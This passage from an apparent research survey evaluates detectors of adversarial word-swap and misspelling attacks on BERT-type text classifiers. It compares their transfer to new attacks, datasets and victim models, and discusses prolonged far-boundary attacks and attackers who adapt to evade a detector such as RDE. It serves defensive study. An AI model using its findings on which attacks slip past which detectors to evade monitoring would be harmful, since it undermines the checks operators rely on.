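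Length is harder to rule out as an explanation for weaker detection. SNLI hypotheses are less than half as long as SST-2 sentences, which average 19 words. However, MultiNLI pairs are about as long as AG-News items (averaging 34 and 35.5 words), and detection is much weaker on MultiNLI. This suggests that total length is not the whole explanation, although the results come from different attacks and experiments.

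The datasets also differ in how easily attacks succeed. The table gives Yin and colleagues' attack success rates against BERT, with the number of attacked texts in each test set in brackets. Each set had as many authentic texts as attacked ones.

| Attack | SNLI | SST-2 | Yelp | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 96.7% (2,222) | 95.1% (1,290) | 93.8% (738) | 81.4% (1,625) |
| BAE | 64.0% (1,605) | 58.9% (412) | 53.7% (1,039) | 14.3% (278) |
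| Pruthi | 74.4% (1,846) | 36.0% (111) | 11.5% (1,036) | 11.1% (239) |

All three attacks succeed most often on SNLI and least often on AG-News. ADDMU's average recall follows the opposite order, except that SNLI and SST-2 tie. This may be because there is little for a detector to find when one small swap changes the model's label. But four datasets are too few to separate this effect from those of text length or task. Ease of attack also cannot explain the word-swap results in Liu and colleagues' study, where the attack succeeded on about 40% of correctly labelled texts in both MultiNLI and IMDB.

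BERT's confidence may matter too. Yin and colleagues needed a lower confidence target for their prolonged attacks on SNLI than on the other datasets to match authentic texts, so BERT is probably less confident on authentic SNLI pairs. This would particularly hurt MSP, which uses low confidence as a sign of attack.

### Detectors without results on sentence pairs

Many detectors were introduced without results on natural language inference. *CASN* (Bao, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that removes noise from a text's internal vector step by step and measures how far the vector moves. The paper reports AUCs of 89.1% to 99.9% with BERT as the victim model, but only on SST-2, IMDB and AG-News. WDR, UAPAD and the sharpness detector also have results only on reviews and news, so at least four detectors from 2022 and 2023 remain untested on sentence pairs.

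Newer work has not added results on natural language inference. Zhu and colleagues' tests of RTD-Guard, Tuck and Verma's tests of GPS, and the 2025 rerun of WDR, FGWS and UAPAD used only reviews and news. RTD-Guard's results on single texts are a poor guide to its performance on inference because its five masks could cover more than half of an SNLI hypothesis.

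## Performance on attacks, datasets and victim models the detector was not built on

Tuck and Verma trained the detector GPS on texts with misspelled words, and it had an F1 of 94.3% on other texts of that kind. Its F1 was 64.9% on texts from BERT-Attack, which swaps whole words. A version trained on BERT-Attack reached 84.4% on those texts, so about 20 of the 29 points lost came from the mismatch in training data, and the rest from the BERT-Attack texts being harder to detect.

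A detector trained on attacked texts may learn patterns specific to one attack program, such as PWWS's frequent use of rare synonyms. Even a detector with no trained part has a threshold that depends on the texts used to set it. If authentic texts in another dataset tend to get more suspicious scores, the same threshold produces more false alarms there.

Three things can differ between the test and actual use:

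- **A new attack** changes only the attacked texts. The false positive rate stays the same, but recall may fall.
- **A new dataset** changes the authentic texts as well, so both rates can move.
- **A new victim model** changes the probabilities or internal vectors that the detector works with. It also changes the attacked texts, because an attack searches for words that fool that particular model.

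Poor results on new attacks are the hardest to remedy, because a detector's operators can't know which attack to expect. They can retrain or recalibrate the detector for a new victim model or dataset, since they know their own victim model and can collect their own authentic texts.

### WDR on 28 combinations

Mosca and colleagues trained two versions of WDR on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT, one with 3,000 IMDB texts and the other with 2,400 AG-News texts. Half the texts in each set had been attacked. They then tested both versions without retraining, mostly on balanced sets of 500 texts. The table shows F1 when only the attack, the dataset or the victim model differs from training. LSTM and CNN are older types of neural network, and IGA is an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to search for word swaps.

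| Difference from training | Trained on IMDB | Trained on AG-News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| Victim model BERT | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Victim model LSTM | 84.1% | 94.0% |
| Victim model CNN | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| Dataset AG-News or IMDB | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| Dataset Rotten Tomatoes | 74.1% | 75.8% |
| Attack TextFooler | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| Attack IGA | 88.5% | 86.7% |
| Attack BAE | 88.0% | 86.4% |

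For two datasets, the table gives scores for both a WDR detector trained on that dataset and one trained on the other. On AG-News, the detector trained on IMDB scores 93.1% and the one trained on AG-News scores 93.6%. On IMDB, the detector trained on AG-News scores 91.4% and the one trained on IMDB scores 92.1%. Moving between film reviews and news items therefore lowers WDR's score by less than a point, which is within the margins of error.

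The low scores on Rotten Tomatoes probably have little to do with transfer. The 2025 rerun trained WDR separately for each dataset, and WDR's accuracy on these short reviews was still only 55.5% to 77.1%. Mosca and colleagues suggest that even an unattacked short text may contain a few words that strongly affect the prediction.

WDR does worse on Rotten Tomatoes mainly because it flags more authentic reviews as attacked. When the version trained on IMDB keeps its original threshold, its false positive rate rises from about 10% on IMDB to about 36% on Rotten Tomatoes, while recall falls from 94.2% to 85.1%. These figures assume that the paper's F1 scores for WDR are the average of two F1 scores, one for attacked and one for authentic texts, which is the only reading that fits its results at different thresholds.

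WDR's best F1 is 95.9%, on Yelp reviews attacked with TextFooler, with BERT as the victim model. The dataset, attack and victim model all differ from those used in training. WDR's worst F1 is 68.5%, on Rotten Tomatoes reviews attacked with BAE. Recall there is 82.2%, with a margin of 9 points across 30 random choices of training texts. The margin is about 1 point on the combination used in training, so the choice of training texts matters much more under unfamiliar conditions.

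#### The lead over FGWS

Mosca and colleagues report that WDR beat FGWS in 22 of 28 configurations and did worse in five, with an average lead of 8.96 points. The version of WDR trained on AG-News had both the largest lead, 41.6 points on Rotten Tomatoes with BAE, and the largest deficit, 5.0 points on Yelp with PWWS.

The average somewhat overstates WDR's advantage over FGWS. The 28 configurations include two with matching training and test conditions, and nine of the test combinations count twice because both versions of WDR were tested on them. The six configurations with BAE, against which FGWS is weak, account for 72% of the total lead. In the other 22, WDR leads by 3.2 points on average.

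The two detectors' F1 scores may not measure the same thing either. FGWS has an F1 of 29.4% on Rotten Tomatoes with BAE. If this were an average over both classes, like WDR's, FGWS would have to be much worse than guessing, so its F1 more likely covers only the attacked texts. Converting FGWS's scores to the two-class average reduces WDR's mean lead from 9.0 points to about 5.4. On Rotten Tomatoes with BAE, the lead of the version trained on IMDB shrinks from 39 points to about 20, with a false positive rate of around 44% for WDR. (It would be 58% if WDR's F1 covered only attacked texts.)

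WDR still outperforms FGWS in most configurations after this correction. However, FGWS still performs better on Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes against PWWS, the attack both detectors were tuned on.

### GPS and the claim that it needs no retraining

In GPS's main results, the training and test conditions match. Tuck and Verma tested three datasets (IMDB, Yelp and AG-News), three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which misspells words) and two victim models (RoBERTa and DeBERTa). Five of the 18 combinations fall below the 85% accuracy in their summary. All five involve BERT-Attack, and the lowest accuracy is 75.5%, on IMDB with DeBERTa. Averaged over datasets and victim models, accuracy is 92.9% against DeepWordBug, 89.4% against TextFooler and 83.2% against BERT-Attack.

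Tuck and Verma also claim that GPS generalises to unseen datasets, attacks and victim models without retraining. They compare each detector's F1 on familiar conditions with its F1 on new ones, which mixes the effect of transfer with the difficulty of the new texts. For example, the F1 of GPS trained on DeBERTa rises from 85.2% to 88.0% when the victim model is RoBERTa. They attribute this to richer representations in DeBERTa, the larger model. But GPS trained on RoBERTa reaches 88.6% on RoBERTa, so texts that attack RoBERTa may be easier to detect, and F1 is still 0.6 points lower when GPS is trained on DeBERTa instead.

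For each of their transfer tests, the next table compares the F1 of a detector trained on the test condition with the F1 of one trained on a different condition.

| Test condition | Matched training | Other training | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.2% | 87.8% (Yelp) | 2.4 |
| Yelp | 88.3% | 85.5% (IMDB) | 2.8 |
| RoBERTa | 88.6% | 88.0% (DeBERTa) | 0.6 |
| DeBERTa | 85.2% | 82.7% (RoBERTa) | 2.5 |
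| TextFooler | 90.4% | 87.5% (BERT-Attack) | 2.9 |
| TextFooler | 90.4% | 87.5% (DeepWordBug) | 2.9 |
| DeepWordBug | 94.3% | 91.5% (TextFooler) | 2.8 |
| DeepWordBug | 94.3% | 86.2% (BERT-Attack) | 8.1 |
| BERT-Attack | 84.4% | 83.9% (TextFooler) | 0.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 84.4% | 64.9% (DeepWordBug) | 19.5 |

In eight of the ten tests, GPS loses less than three points, which supports the claim for moderate changes. However, a detector trained on misspellings is no use against BERT-Attack. Its F1 is 64.9%, and if that refers to the attacked class, flagging every text in a balanced set would score higher, at 66.7%. Tuck and Verma argue that moving from a weaker to a stronger attack is inherently difficult.

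The changes of dataset and victim model were also small. The only change of dataset was between Yelp and IMDB, which both consist of long reviews with the same two labels. The victim models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, are related and similar in size. In the tests with a new dataset or victim model, GPS had been trained on all three attacks, so no test combined a new attack with a new dataset.

#### Finding the changed words

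GPS might carry over to new attacks if it succeeds by finding the changed words, whatever program changed them. Tuck and Verma measured how high GPS ranks the changed words by importance and correlated this with detection accuracy. The correlation was 0.65 for BERT-Attack, 0.52 for TextFooler and −0.10 for DeepWordBug, which is not significantly different from zero. The abstract gives 0.65 for word-level attacks in general, but that figure is for BERT-Attack alone.

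Each correlation rests on 24 data points, one for each combination of three datasets, two victim models and four ways of ranking words, including a random order. The correlations therefore show that better ranking methods tend to go with better detectors, but they don't show that GPS catches the particular texts whose changed words it finds. By dataset, the correlation is 0.90 on AG-News, 0.72 on Yelp and only 0.26 on IMDB, which is not significant. On IMDB reviews with misspellings, masking random words gives about 93% accuracy, so GPS evidently doesn't need to find the changed words there.

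### Detectors that need no attacked texts for training

The sharpness detector by Zheng and colleagues compares a single score with a fixed threshold. In tests by Tuck and Verma, its F1 on IMDB was 75.5% with a threshold set on Yelp, compared with 88.6% with one set on IMDB. On Yelp, using the IMDB threshold lowered F1 by 14.8 points. Changing the victim model lowered it by 6 to 8 points, while changing the attack lowered it very little. We would expect this pattern if the right threshold depends largely on the authentic texts and the victim model. Recalibrating the threshold on authentic texts from the new source might recover much of the loss, although Tuck and Verma did not test this.

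RDE can fail even when the operator refits it to the victim model. Yin and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on SST-2 with a BiLSTM, a small recurrent network, as the victim model. At a false positive rate of 10%, RDE's F1 against TextFooler was 15.6%, compared with 86.2% for FGWS and 93.7% for ADDMU. RDE's score corresponds to a recall of about 9%, which is no better than flagging sentences at random. With BERT as the victim model, RDE catches 62.9% of TextFooler's adversarial sentences.

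Yoo and colleagues call RDE model-agnostic, but they report detection results only for BERT and RoBERTa. The experiment with one small recurrent network shows that a company with a different kind of classifier should test RDE before relying on it, though a single experiment can't show that RDE fails on recurrent networks in general.

### Nine attacks instead of four

STAKEOUT, the benchmark that Colombo and colleagues released in 2023, adds five attacks to the four in the 2022 benchmark. It covers IMDB, AG-News and SST-2, with BERT and RoBERTa as victim models. The table shows the false positive rate at 90% recall for attacks on BERT. Kuleshov is another attack that swaps words, and TextBugger, DeepWordBug and Pruthi change characters.

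| Attack | In the 2022 benchmark | LAROUSSE | Mahalanobis distance | GPT-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler-adjusted | Yes | 7.9% | 27.3% | 70.3% |
| TextFooler | Yes | 18.3% | 34.9% | 48.6% |
| BAE | Yes | 22.9% | 39.3% | 73.0% |
| PWWS | Yes | 28.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% |
| TextBugger | No | 32.7% | 51.3% | 46.7% |
| Kuleshov | No | 47.0% | 67.4% | 65.1% |
| DeepWordBug | No | 48.8% | 60.0% | 38.8% |
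| IGA | No | 60.9% | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| Pruthi | No | 68.9% | 67.0% | 74.2% |

The four attacks from the 2022 benchmark are the easiest for both detectors that use the victim model's internal vectors. LAROUSSE's false positive rate averages 19% on these four and 52% on the five new ones. Results on the 2022 benchmark therefore probably overstate how well detectors of this type would handle other attacks.

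The figures for IGA and TextFooler-adjusted need some caution. IGA did not work on IMDB, the easiest dataset for LAROUSSE, so the IGA average covers only the two harder datasets. TextFooler-adjusted produces few attacked texts from short sentences, so its figures are based on less data. Removing both attacks would narrow the range for LAROUSSE, but it would still run from 18% to 69%.

Colombo and colleagues conclude that attacks on whole words are harder to detect than attacks on characters. Their averages for BERT suggest the opposite, since LAROUSSE has a higher mean false positive rate on the three character-based attacks (50%) than on the other six (31%). They also say that efficient attacks are easier to detect, but the attack LAROUSSE detects most easily is TextFooler-adjusted, which rarely succeeds. Neither rule would help much in predicting how well a detector will perform on a new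 attack.

The GPT-2 score, which measures how improbable the wording is, has the worst average of the three but does best on DeepWordBug. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of scores to get a stronger detector. The best detector also varies by dataset. On SST-2, LAROUSSE's false positive rate is 42.8%, against 52.4% for the better version of the Mahalanobis detector. On AG-News, the Mahalanobis detector has the lower rate, at 23.9% against 39.8% for LAROUSSE.

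### Texts misclassified with high confidence

A new attack can cause problems for a detector even if it draws on the same vocabulary as earlier attacks. Yin and colleagues use prolonged attacks, which continue until the victim model is confident in the wrong label, and call the results far-boundary examples. In one news item about Cisco, replacing "company" with "firm" led the model to give the wrong topic a probability of 63%. The prolonged attack changed three other words and reached 95%.

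The table gives recall on ordinary and far-boundary texts at a false positive rate of 10%, with BERT as the victim model. Each figure is an average over four attacks, except for FGWS, where it is an average over TextFooler and BAE.

| Detector | SST-2 | Yelp | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.7% → 27.5% | 69.5% → 64.2% | 90.6% → 72.9% |
| RDE | 55.2% → 25.2% | 64.0% → 49.0% | 91.5% → 67.3% |
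| DIST | 59.1% → 24.0% | 69.7% → 62.2% | 90.5% → 62.5% |
| FGWS | 50.3% → 41.1% | 61.0% → 62.1% | 73.9% → 78.7% |
| Perplexity | 27.9% → 33.1% | 40.4% → 44.1% | 53.0% → 59.9% |
| ADDMU | 60.6% → 55.0% | 75.2% → 73.2% | 97.8% → 89.0% |

MSP flags texts with low confidence, so the design of the test lowers its performance. RDE and DIST measure distances in the victim model's feature space, yet their performance falls just as much, which suggests that they had largely been detecting low confidence too. The largest drop is DIST's, from 64.0% to 20.7% on SST-2 sentences attacked with TextFooler. The perplexity detector improves on all three datasets because longer attacks leave more odd wording.

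Some of the older detectors' F1 scores fall below 50% here, which Yin and colleagues wrongly describe as worse than random guessing. At a false positive rate of 10%, random flagging gives an F1 of 16.7% on a balanced set, well below RDE's 45.0% on SST-2 with TextFooler.

ADDMU loses less performance because even when a classifier gives a label a probability of 95%, its predictions can vary when ADDMU masks some of the words or switches off parts of the network. However, the claim that ADDMU keeps more than 90% of its performance is true of AUC for all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, but of recall for only eight. On SST-2 with TextBugger, recall falls from 73.3% to 50.5%, and on SNLI it falls with every attack. The SST-2 figures are imprecise because they are based on only 90 to 295 far-boundary texts per attack.

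The far-boundary texts are not obviously worse English than ordinary attacked texts, so a human reviewer would have little more evidence of tampering. Paid raters scored them 3.90 out of 5 on SST-2 for preserving the original meaning, compared with 3.96 for ordinary attacked texts, and an automatic checker found only slightly more grammatical errors.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All the changes described so far could happen without anyone trying to evade the detector. An attacker who knows a detector is in place, and roughly how it works, can adapt to it and lower its scores.

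Yoo and colleagues tested attackers with partial knowledge of RDE on IMDB. The table shows how AUC changed in percentage points.

| Detector | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, RoBERTa | PWWS, BERT | PWWS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | −3.0 | −5.7 | −2.8 | −5.2 |
| MLE | −1.5 | −3.6 | −1.7 | −3.2 |
| FGWS | +0.8 | +2.5 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Perplexity | +2.1 | +6.0 | +2.0 | +5.6 |

The paper gives RDE's largest loss as 5.0 points, but the AUCs of 98.6% and 92.9% differ by 5.7. With RoBERTa and PWWS, FGWS now has a higher AUC than RDE (95.3% compared with 92.0%). These attackers had adapted to RDE but not to FGWS, so the result doesn't show that FGWS would be safer against attackers who had adapted to it.

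RDE's losses look small next to those on far-boundary texts, and Yin and colleagues say the problem is more severe than this experiment suggests. Much of the difference comes from the metric. In Yin and colleagues' own tests with TextFooler, RDE's AUC fell by 5.0 points on SST-2, 6.9 on Yelp and 4.5 on AG-News, similar to the losses on IMDB, but its recall at a 10% false positive rate fell by 24 to 41 points.

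Yoo and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they slightly adjusted the victim model using 80 attacked texts that the detector had already caught, RDE regained 0.9 to 2.5 points of AUC, and the victim model's accuracy hardly changed. But this requires attacked texts, and one of RDE's main advantages is that it can work without them.

An attacker with full access to the victim model could evade RDE altogether, although the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and differed more from the original meaning. Human readers or a detector that checks the wording might still notice these texts.

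There is less evidence for the other detectors. Mosca and colleagues name adaptive attackers as a priority for future work. Colombo and colleagues argue that LAROUSSE is harder to attack because its score has no usable gradient, but they leave testing this to others. A detector that resists one method of evasion could still be vulnerable to others.

### Large language models as victim models

The papers that introduced WDR, RDE, ADDMU, LAROUSSE and GPS contain no tests with a large language model as the victim. The victim models for GPS, the most recent of these detectors, were RoBERTa (125 million parameters) and DeBERTa (184 million). Zhu and colleagues' 2026 comparison of RTD-Guard with older detectors used BERT. The 2025 rerun of WDR and FGWS included T5, an older model that generates text, but used it as an ordinary classifier.

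Perplexity detectors are the exception, because Sultana and colleagues' 2025 tests used large language models as the victims. The detectors missed most of the attacked texts in those tests. Language models also wrote the attacked texts, so the texts probably read more fluently than TextFooler's output.

Such tests are needed because Charmer, a 2024 attack cited by Tuck and Verma, has high success rates against both BERT and large language models. But the detectors can't always be applied directly to large language models. GPS replaces words with the blank marker used in the victim model's training, a marker that most text-generating models lack. RDE needs the model's internal vectors, and WDR and RTD-Guard need its label probabilities, but a company that rents a large language model may receive only the text of its answers.
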